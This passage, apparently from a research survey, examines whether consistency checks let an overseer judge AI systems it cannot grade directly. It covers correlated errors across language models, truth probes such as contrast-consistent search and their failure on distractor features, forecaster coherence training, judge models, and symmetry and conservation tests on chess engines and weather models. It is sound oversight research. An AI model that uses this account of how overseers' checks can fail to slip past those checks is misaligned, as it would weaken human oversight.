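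This problem may grow as models improve. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) found that models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong. Suppose one model is consistent on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and a second is consistent on 95% and 80%. If half of each model's answers are right, a consistent answer from the first is right with probability 0.67, and one from the second with probability 0.54. The second model is more consistent, but its consistency is weaker evidence that any single answer is right. The correlation of 0.79 among large models therefore helps an overseer choose a model, but may not help much in deciding which of its answers to accept.

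An overseer can expose a false belief more easily by asking a question that depends on both that belief and other facts. The model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may also say correctly that the country's parliament meets in Canberra. Conditional forecasts similarly make a model combine numbers it would otherwise give one at a time, which may be another reason they tracked accuracy better than rewording did.

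### When different models make the same mistake

If one model repeats its own errors, an overseer might ask a second model from another company. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

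How often two models shared a wrong answer depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure rises by two percentage points if the models come from the same company, and to about 74% if they are instead both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

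Accurate models make fewer errors, and those errors tend to be on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Some of the agreement between models' wrong answers therefore reflects the questions more than the models. To allow for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Whether the agreement comes from the questions or the models matters for understanding the models, but an overseer faces the same tempting wrong answers either way.

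In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there is no way to tell from the vote which one.

Correlated errors can make agreement between models much less useful to an overseer. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right with probability 0.94. If instead both are wrong on 20% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, the probability is 0.78, not much better than the 0.70 from asking one model.

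Forecasts seem to have the same problem, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The models had probably seen the outcomes of 27% of the questions in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 without those questions.

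This method gives a high correlation even for forecasters whose predictions are unrelated, because every model's error contains the same outcome. If a third of questions resolve yes, and two forecasters give unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.71. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models' probabilities of yes were too high on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. An overseer who averaged the three forecasts would still get a number about 11 points too high.

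## Experiments that make models obey constraints

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, an overseer might try to make a model accurate by making it consistent. Developers can train the model to satisfy a constraint, or a program can adjust the model's answers afterwards until they satisfy it. Either way, the result is one of the candidates that satisfy the constraint, and something else has to determine which one.

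### Physics in place of labels

Developers usually train a neural network on *labels*, the correct outputs for a set of example inputs. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, used a law of physics instead. They filmed a pillow flying across a webcam's view 65 times and trained a network to report its height in each frame. A thrown object's height traces a parabola over time, and gravity fixes how sharply the parabola bends. For each run of five frames, training reduced the gap between the network's five answers and the closest such parabola.

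On new images, the network's heights had a correlation of 0.901 with heights that people had marked by hand. A network trained on labels reached 0.945, and random outputs would have scored 0.121. The constraint worked well here because it rules out the simplest wrong answer, reporting the same height in every frame, which does not fit the parabola of a falling pillow.

The test would not have caught every error, however. The formula in the paper multiplies acceleration by time squared but omits the factor of one half. If the program used the formula as printed, the network's heights would be doubled, but the correlation would be the same because correlation does not depend on scale.

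The next experiment tracked a man walking across the frame at a roughly constant speed. If the positions *y* satisfy that constraint, so do λ*y* + *C* for any numbers λ and *C*. With λ = 0, the network outputs the same position for every image, and Stewart and Ermon found that training always led to this solution. They fixed this with two extra terms, one that rewarded the network for spreading out its answers and one that penalized answers outside the range from 0 to 10. Without the second term, the network could have increased the first term's reward without limit by increasing λ.

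The tracker trained with the constraint had a correlation of 0.954 with the true positions, compared with 0.805 for a network trained on labels. This comparison overstates the constraint's advantage, because there were only 11 films and the network trained on labels had memorized them, with a correlation of 0.998 on its training footage. The extra terms also cannot distinguish λ from −λ, so a tracker that swapped left and right would satisfy them equally well. The swap would not have lowered its score, because the scoring used the true positions to fit the best scale and shift for each film.

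A third experiment used pictures of video-game characters in which Mario appears whenever Peach does. Two networks had to learn to detect the two characters from that rule alone. Answering "yes" to everything satisfies the rule, so Stewart and Ermon added terms that rewarded varied answers. One false solution remained, in which the first network detects Peach correctly and the second reports Mario when both characters are present or both are absent. This second network is wrong on every picture without Peach. Stewart and Ermon excluded this solution by making each network base its answer on a single small region of the picture, because one region cannot show that both characters are absent from the whole picture.

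Two decades earlier, Sill and Abu-Mostafa had used constraints to supplement labels instead of replacing them. In their credit card and medical diagnosis problems, they trained networks on labelled cases with an added penalty for breaking monotonicity. Performance improved by a statistically significant amount on both. They did not need extra terms to rule out trivial solutions, because a network that gives every applicant the same score is monotonic but does badly on the labelled cases.

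### Searching for truth inside a model

Nobody has an equation for the truth of a sentence, but truth obeys the negation rule. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule to look for truth inside language models. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat misconceptions even if it represents the right answer internally, so they ignored the model's replies and examined its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

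Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. It writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (call this text *x*⁺) and once by "No" (*x*⁻), and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself is no longer the most obvious difference between them. Finally, it trains a *probe*, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability *p* that a text is true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

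[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is the negation rule. The second penalizes hedging, because a probe that gives 50% for everything would satisfy the first. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 gets a total penalty of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

A probe that gives 0.2 and 0.9 also scores 0.05. Swapping the two probabilities never changes the loss, so every solution has a mirror image that labels true statements false, like majority rule and its opposite in the voting example. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test questions and reported the better one, which uses one bit of information from the answer key. They also point out that conjunctions could identify the correct version without any labels. If the probe has separated true statements from false ones, joining a statement from each group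 with "and" produces a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

Across ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one reply. Probes trained on labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions to make the model UnifiedQA more likely to answer wrongly too. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after).

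Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy the same consistency conditions as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "No" text always gives one probability of 1 and one of 0, so both terms of the loss reach their minimum of zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple formula can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice.

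The researchers trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The method worked with the standard prompts. Then they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word, some with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict it. In another test, the probes had to sort articles by topic, and the prompt described only Alice's general outlook. Nearly half the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned her opinion.

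The training therefore finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which in ordinary film reviews happens to be whether the review is positive. A standard statistical technique that looks for the largest source of variation, with no negation rule, made similar predictions, so the constraint may have contributed little to the original results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their final word, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

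Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), imposes a more demanding condition. It searches for a set of labels for many examples at once and scores each set by

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a weight. *Mutual predictability* measures how well a language model can predict each label after reading all the other labelled examples. A contradiction is, for instance, rating each of two replies better than the other. Each term covers a weakness in the other. Giving every example the same label would make the labels very easy to predict, but it would create contradictions. Avoiding contradictions still allows an enormous number of labellings, so mutual predictability does most of the choosing.

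Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels at judging solutions to arithmetic problems and recognizing popular misconceptions. But the method did no better than guessing when the correct labels followed an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Like contrast-consistent search, it can recover only distinctions that are already salient in the model. That is often enough to recover the truth, but a misconception that fits well with a model's other beliefs would be highly predictable too.

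### Correcting a forecaster's answers

A forecaster's probabilities are visible, so a program can correct them directly. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that does this. It takes a question, writes a logically related one, asks an ordinary forecaster both, and replaces the answers with the prices that a bettor exploiting the inconsistency would set. If the forecaster answers 20% to the question about colds and 70% to its negation, the corrected answers are 24.7% and 75.3%.

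The corrected forecaster can still be inconsistent. Suppose the original forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The corrected forecaster averages the first two numbers to answer the question, giving about 55%, and the last two to answer the paraphrase, giving about 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction repeatedly, up to four times, with GPT-4o mini as the original forecaster. Each round made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the correction, with the largest gains for negation and the smallest for the expected evidence rule. But the forecasts did not become reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

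This is surprising at first, because making the two replies about colds coherent always improved their combined Brier score. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short general proof that replacing a set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set (a *projection*) reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. But the guarantee covers the total error across the related questions, and an overseer usually cares about one of them.

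An example from Yuan and colleagues shows the difference. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the projection moves the first forecast from exactly right to 5 points off, and the second from 20 points off to 15. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025.

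The averages that Yuan and colleagues report suggest how this can cancel out over many questions. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. A projection that uses only the negation rule always gives the two forecasts in a pair the same Brier score, which is the average of the two original scores minus a quarter of the squared gap. The squared gap averaged 0.047, so the average score after projection is 0.152, which improves the negations but not the original questions.

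Yuan and colleagues looked for a correction that would also improve accuracy. For each of 1,587 questions, a language model generated roughly six related ones, including the negation, a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately and recorded its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and reasoning for each group of related questions and revised the forecasts. Its training penalized error on questions with known outcomes, inconsistency, and distance from the original forecasts. The table compares this method with alternatives, and negative numbers are improvements.

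| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities sum to 1 | Change in violations of the implication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
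| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, shown repeated forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Trained model, not shown the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than a plain average of ten forecasts, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate than before. Removing the penalty for inconsistency from training made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, and neither did removing all the related questions. Removing the reasoning reduced accuracy much more, leaving the trained model no more accurate than the projection even though it had learned from the same outcomes.

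This makes sense in the election example. An overseer who sees only 40% and 50% cannot tell which number to change. The reasoning may reveal that one forecast relied on recent polls and the other on a general impression of the candidate. However, the trained model's lead over the average of ten forecasts could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.21), and the average needs no training or known outcomes. Averaging also reduced negation errors by 76%, as a side effect of smoothing out random variation.

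### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to avoid incoherence, rather than using a program to correct its answers afterward. In each round, a program computed the profit that a bettor could guarantee from the model's probabilities, and training reduced that profit. The bettor could exploit inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation, or for the same statement in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Both this model and a comparison model that faced no bettor also trained on ordinary facts with known answers.

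On new statements, the typical guaranteed profit from negations fell to 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for the comparison model. But two of the four runs had collapsed and did no better than guessing on questions that required chaining several comparisons, while the comparison models averaged 95%. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, neither of which gives a bettor a guaranteed profit. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 50%. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

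The next experiment added an anchor, a training penalty on the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth whenever the truth of a statement in a bet was known. Eight of ten runs were then stable. The guaranteed profit from negations was 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% for the comparison models. Dragonevskiy also gave the bettor's profit less weight and kept the best version from each run, as judged on a separate set of questions. The anchored models also did well in four further runs with the original weight, which suggests that the lower weight was not the main reason for the improvement.

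A later experiment separated the two ingredients by training with the anchor and no bettor.

| Training | Typical guaranteed profit from negations | Average guaranteed profit from two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, anchor and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone more than halved the incoherence on negations, because a model that learns the truth values of a statement and its negation has also learned that they are opposites. It did not reduce incoherence on the two formats, where the bettor produced all of the improvement. The bettor therefore added coherence that labels alone did not provide, but it did not clearly improve accuracy, since the gain of 1.6 points on new facts is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

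The results are also sensitive to the balance between the bettor and the anchor. With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four collapsed to 51% on facts. Four runs with either a smaller weight on the bettor or a larger weight on the anchor did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show how reliably these changes prevent it.

Dragonevskiy also tried projection on the original model, without training. On pairs of negations, the share of statements the model judged correctly rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs in different formats, the share fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is consistent with the guarantee about squared error, because a small shift that reduces the total squared error can still move an answer to the wrong side of 50%.

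### Rewarding agreement

When answers are not probabilities and developers lack labels, they sometimes reward a model for agreeing with its own usual answer or with the answers of other models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared these two rewards with a reward for correct answers. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school mathematics problems, then trained on up to two solutions per problem whose final answer matched a target. The target was the model's own most common answer, the consensus of three other models, or the correct answer.

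The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on new grade-school problems, on 500 competition problems and on graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Target | Competition mathematics | Grade-school mathematics | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Own most common answer | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| | Consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
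| | Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | Own most common answer | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| | Consensus of other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| | Correct answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

For the smaller model, consensus worked much better than self-agreement on competition problems and nearly as well as training on correct answers. Liu's explanation is that a weak model that trains on its own most common answers reinforces its own mistakes, while other models make different ones. The three other models may also have been better at mathematics, since two of them specialize in it. In that case, much of the gain would come from learning from stronger models, which an overseer of the strongest available system would not have.

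The advantage disappeared for the larger model. Liu writes that consensus matched or beat self-agreement on every test, but in the paper's table, self-agreement is ahead on two of the three. The gaps are tiny, two or three problems out of 500 in competition mathematics and about one question in science. Liu ran each version once and advises against drawing conclusions from differences of less than a point. The larger model also gained less on grade-school problems from correct answers than from either kind of agreement, which is hard to explain unless something else contributed. Unlike the smaller model, it had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the gain may have come from practice at writing complete solutions. When Liu used a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, none of the three rewards improved its accuracy.

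Agreement is a better target in some subjects than in others. When four larger models agreed unanimously, they were right on 99.5% of the competition problems but on only 77% of the science questions. Liu examined the six science questions on which the panel's unanimous answer differed from the answer key. Two were grading mistakes, and in the other four the models shared an assumption. On one of these, all the models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. A model rewarded for agreeing with that panel would learn to make the same assumptions.

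Some questions have no answer key. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether a conversation breaks a list of rules, which developers use in training other models. They used a simplified version of 57 rules that OpenAI had published for its own models. Breaking one rule breaks the list, so a judge's verdict on the whole list should follow from its verdicts on the separate rules. The judges often contradicted themselves, usually by being more lenient with the whole list. One judge flagged advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old as breaking a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given that rule along with the others.

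Liao and colleagues trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, by rewarding it when its verdict on the whole list of rules matched what its earlier verdicts on the separate rules implied. On new conversations, the share of contradictory verdicts fell from 71% to 37.5%. The judge changed 36% of its verdicts on the whole list but under 4% of its verdicts on single rules, and it did not end up always giving the same verdict.

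The training treated the separate verdicts as correct, but Liao and colleagues say that training in the other direction would have been equally valid. The separate verdicts may be unreliable. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each rule, and these mistakes are independent, it will report at least one violation among 57 rules in 68% of conversations that break none. A judge trained to agree with those verdicts would become more consistent but much too strict.

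### Choosing the anchors

The experiments without anchors succeeded when the constraint left few candidates and other choices in the design excluded the useless ones, as with the parabola constraint in the pillow experiment. The negation rule and agreement between verdicts leave far more candidates, so the outcome depended on which feature was most prominent or which set of answers the experimenters decided to trust.

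A few anchors can help a lot if the remaining candidates disagree on them. One known answer is enough to choose between a good probe and its mirror image. To choose between the truth and Alice's opinion, an overseer needs reviews that Alice misjudged, because reviews she judged correctly fit both. An anchored model may also learn to follow a new feature, such as the opinions of whoever supplied the anchors.

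When there are plenty of anchors, as in Yuan and colleagues' forecasts, the constraint adds consistency but little or no accuracy. Consistency is still useful, because a person can't act on two forecasts that contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues' anchors were the outcomes of events that resolved within a year, and the experiment did not test whether a model trained on them would forecast better for 2040, when an overseer would most need help.

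## Tests on systems whose answers people cannot grade

Chess engines play better than any person, and AI weather models match or beat the best physical simulations on most scores. Nobody can tell whether a single engine evaluation or ten-day forecast is right just by looking at it. But people can grade these systems over many games and forecasts, by counting wins and losses and comparing the forecasts with the weather that followed. Chess and weather are therefore good for testing whether systems that break constraints also give worse answers. Predicted molecules and bail decisions are harder cases, because checking a molecule takes a laboratory and a bail decision may have no agreed answer.

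### Chess engines

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They compared its evaluations before and after rotating or reflecting boards without pawns or castling rights, exchanging White and Black, and playing the engine's recommended move. They also tested forced moves, which can't change the expected result because the player has no other legal move. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

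| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most gaps are small. If a draw counts as half a win, a gap of 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points of expected score. The rare large gaps are more serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White had a chance to checkmate. A beginner who could not have found a better move can still see that the two estimates are inconsistent.

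The rates for the four checks are hard to compare. The recommended-move rule is only approximate, and Fluri and colleagues estimate the legitimate shift at about 1/*N* when the game has *N* half-moves (moves by one player) left. With 20 left, that equals the 0.05 threshold, so some of the 19.5% may not be errors. The score for rotations and reflections is the largest gap among seven versions of the same board, which gives Leela several chances to fail. The boards are also artificial, because the researchers had to generate positions without pawns and gave each side the same four random pieces. The 20.2% is therefore weak evidence about how often Leela misjudges positions in real games.

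Exchanging White and Black works on any position, but it exposed the fewest failures. This is probably because Leela's network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the two versions are nearly identical as inputs. If so, the low failure rate mostly confirms that the designers built in the symmetry correctly.

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, supports that reading. Fluri and colleagues limited its search until it scored about even with Leela over at least 1,000 games. It then had gaps above 0.05 in 25.0% of positions when White and Black changed places, against Leela's 0.4%, but in only 7.5% of rotated or reflected boards, against Leela's 20.2%. The exact figures are not comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win much sooner than Leela does. Still, an overseer would rank these two about equally strong engines in opposite orders depending on which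 check they used.

Within a single engine, consistency did improve with strength. When Leela examined 3,200 positions per evaluation instead of 400, the rate of gaps above 0.05 after the recommended move fell by two thirds, from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the rate of gaps above 0.25 fell by 85%, from 0.2% to 0.03%. When Leela examined only one position, and so did no search, the rate of gaps above 0.05 was 53.9%.

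Random testing also understates how bad the worst failures are. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest gaps when rotated by a half turn, and recombined and altered them over 20 generations. Of 50,000 boards, 0.09% had a gap above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random boards. Two reruns gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The ratio is rough because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five boards. The guided search found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling (8.9% compared with 15.0%), so it is useful for finding severe failures but not for estimating how common failures are.

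### What a chess violation was worth

In 2023 Manuel Méndez and colleagues reported many such violations in Stockfish and treated them as signs of faults. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and disagreed about what the violations meant. They first reproduced the original result, finding that when Stockfish looked ten half-moves ahead, exchanging the colours changed the evaluation in 31% of positions at a strict tolerance and 10% at the loosest. But the original positions included random ones and checkmate puzzles, and four strong players they interviewed all called a depth of ten too shallow for any use.

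Martin and colleagues then used 21,000 positions from real games and a search depth of 20. For one of the symmetries, violations fell to 3.4% on average across the tolerances, and to almost none once they ignored differences under 0.3 pawns. Neither change was enough by itself. On the original positions, searching deeper didn't reduce the violations. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, each had a depth beyond which the violations stopped. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish at depth 20 put White 0.66 pawns ahead, but put the same side 2.17 pawns ahead after the colours were exchanged. From depth 25 the two evaluations agreed.

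The cause was the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The engine skips lines that earlier results make irrelevant, so the order affects which lines it explores. Reflecting the board changes that order. Martin and colleagues modified the program to use matching orders on both boards. At depth 10, this removed the difference entirely in 95% of the random positions and 64% of the real ones. At depth 20, it removed the difference in at most 10% of positions, though it left only a small one in about half. They call the behaviour a feature, because a permanent fix would slow the engine without making it play better.

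Each violation proves that Stockfish gave a wrong evaluation at that depth, and anyone who relied on the number was relying on an error. But the error came from an unfinished search, and the remedy is to let the engine run longer. A programmer looking for faults can therefore treat the violation as a false alarm, while an overseer can use it as a warning that the answer has not settled. A settled evaluation can still be wrong, because the searches of both boards can arrive at the same misjudgement.

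Chess engines are much stronger than language models, so they can be used to measure a model's actual error and compare it with the model's inconsistency. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate positions and their left-right mirror images in hundredths of a pawn, with Stockfish as the reference. The table gives their averages converted to pawns.

| Model | Gap between a position and its mirror image | Distance from Stockfish |
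|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Over four kinds of check, excluding rotation, the models ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy, except that the top two swapped places. But the size of a model's inconsistency was a poor guide to the size of its error. A gap of 0.9 pawns means that one evaluation is off by at least 0.45, but Kimi's evaluations were off by four pawns on average, more than the usual value of a knight. Kimi's gap also leaves out 110 of the 500 pairs, nearly all because it failed to evaluate both boards.

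All six models failed when boards were rotated by a half turn. At most 10.6% of the rotated pairs received evaluations within three pawns of each other. The models often called the rotated position illegal, and 818 of these answers described a second king that was not on the board. The check exposed a failure to read the text describing the position, a step that comes before any judgement about chess. An average over the answered pairs hides most of these failures. For DeepSeek, that average covered 32 of 500 pairs.

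### Mass, energy and balance in weather forecasts

AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines decades of observations with a physical simulation. A typical model predicts the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Most have no physical laws built in, so nothing guarantees that the total mass of air stays constant during a forecast.

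Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, measured how much the total mass of dry air drifts in forecasts from FuXi, a leading AI weather model. The atmosphere contains about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of dry air, and the total in ordinary FuXi forecasts had an error on the order of 10¹⁴ kilograms, or one part in 50,000. ERA5, the record from which the models learn, is off by a similar amount because its makers adjust the simulation to fit new observations. *WIND* (2026) gives this as one reason why most AI weather models don't enforce conservation.

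Sha and colleagues trained a second version of FuXi that corrected itself at every step. It adjusted the moisture to restore the mass of dry air, the rainfall to balance the water budget, and the temperature to balance the energy budget. A conservation law can reveal an error in the total energy but not its location, so the program multiplied the temperature everywhere by the same factor. The error in dry air fell by 80 to 95%, and the errors in water and energy fell by factors of a million or more.

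The forecasts improved too, most clearly for rain. Over the first two days of a forecast, the ordinary version scored about 20% worse on rain than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The corrected version was only slightly worse than the physics-based forecast for three days and 5 to 7% better after that. AI models tend to predict light drizzle in dry places such as the Sahara. Excess drizzle breaks the water budget, and correcting for it increased the model's training error, so the model learned to predict less of it. For temperature, pressure and wind, the gains over the ordinary version appeared after about day four.

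In this experiment, violations went with worse forecasts, but the ordinary version, which broke all three laws, still beat the physics-based forecast on nearly every variable except rain. Sha and colleagues write that forecasts which violate conservation laws "are not necessarily inaccurate". The laws also constrain a single forecast very weakly. FuXi predicts five quantities at 13 heights over 65,160 grid cells, about 4.2 million numbers, and the laws constrain only three global totals, so a forecast can satisfy them with every storm in the wrong place.

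Physical balance is a local constraint, so it covers far more of those numbers. In *geostrophic balance*, the force from differences in pressure cancels the force from the Earth's rotation, so the pressure field determines the large-scale wind at each point. The constraint is soft because storms depart from it, and it fails near the equator. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out the area within ten degrees of the equator. It measures how much further a forecast departs from balance than ERA5 does, because demanding perfect balance would penalize realistic storms.

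*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather were about as close to geostrophic balance as the ERA5 reanalysis, after accounting for the models' blurrier output. Yesterday's weather map would also pass this test, so passing it is no evidence that a forecast for tomorrow is right.

Enforcing balance during training has brought modest gains. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) added a penalty for breaking the relation between the temperature of a layer of air and its thickness. Error in the height of a low-altitude pressure surface took about a day longer to reach 60 metres, but another standard score improved only slightly. In the lowest two layers, the imbalance fell from about 0.7 to under 0.05 degrees, which is less than in full-resolution ERA5, the best available reference.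 *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) used a different training constraint and kept geostrophic balance steadier over 30-day forecasts. Nobody expects forecasts that long to get individual days right, so testers mostly have to judge them on realism.

Some violations result from training a model to score well. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, bringing a wind of 20 metres per second from the west in one case and from the east in the other. A forecast of either wind has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 1,600 if it is wrong, an average of 800. A forecast of no wind always has a squared error of 400, so training that minimizes squared error favours it, even though calm can't happen. Both possible winds carry 200 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram of air, and the calm forecast has none. Kasteleyn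 and colleagues describe the same effect in standard weather scores, which penalize a misplaced storm twice, once for leaving it out of the right place and once for putting it in the wrong one.

Some laws still hold after averaging. If each possible outcome contains the same total mass of dry air, so does their average, and an average of balanced winds and pressures is also balanced, because these rules only add quantities or multiply them by constants. But kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind, so averaging loses some of it. An overseer testing a system that reports average outcomes should prefer constraints that still hold after averaging.

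### Small disturbances in the weather

The atmosphere is chaotic, and tiny disturbances grow fastest. When two physical simulations start almost identically, their smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. This *butterfly effect* is a constraint on pairs of answers, and a tester can check it without knowing tomorrow's weather.

AI weather models have done better in tests with larger disturbances than with tiny ones. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran Pangu-Weather through four classical experiments unlike its training data, including a steady source of heat in the tropics, and it responded realistically in all of them. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models with tiny disturbances and found that errors spread to larger scales, but the models had difficulty reproducing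 the errors' rapid early growth. It concludes that future models need better physical constraints.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that remedy. Pangu-Weather comes as four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network has no butterfly effect, and its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network amplifies small disturbances much as a physical simulation does, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

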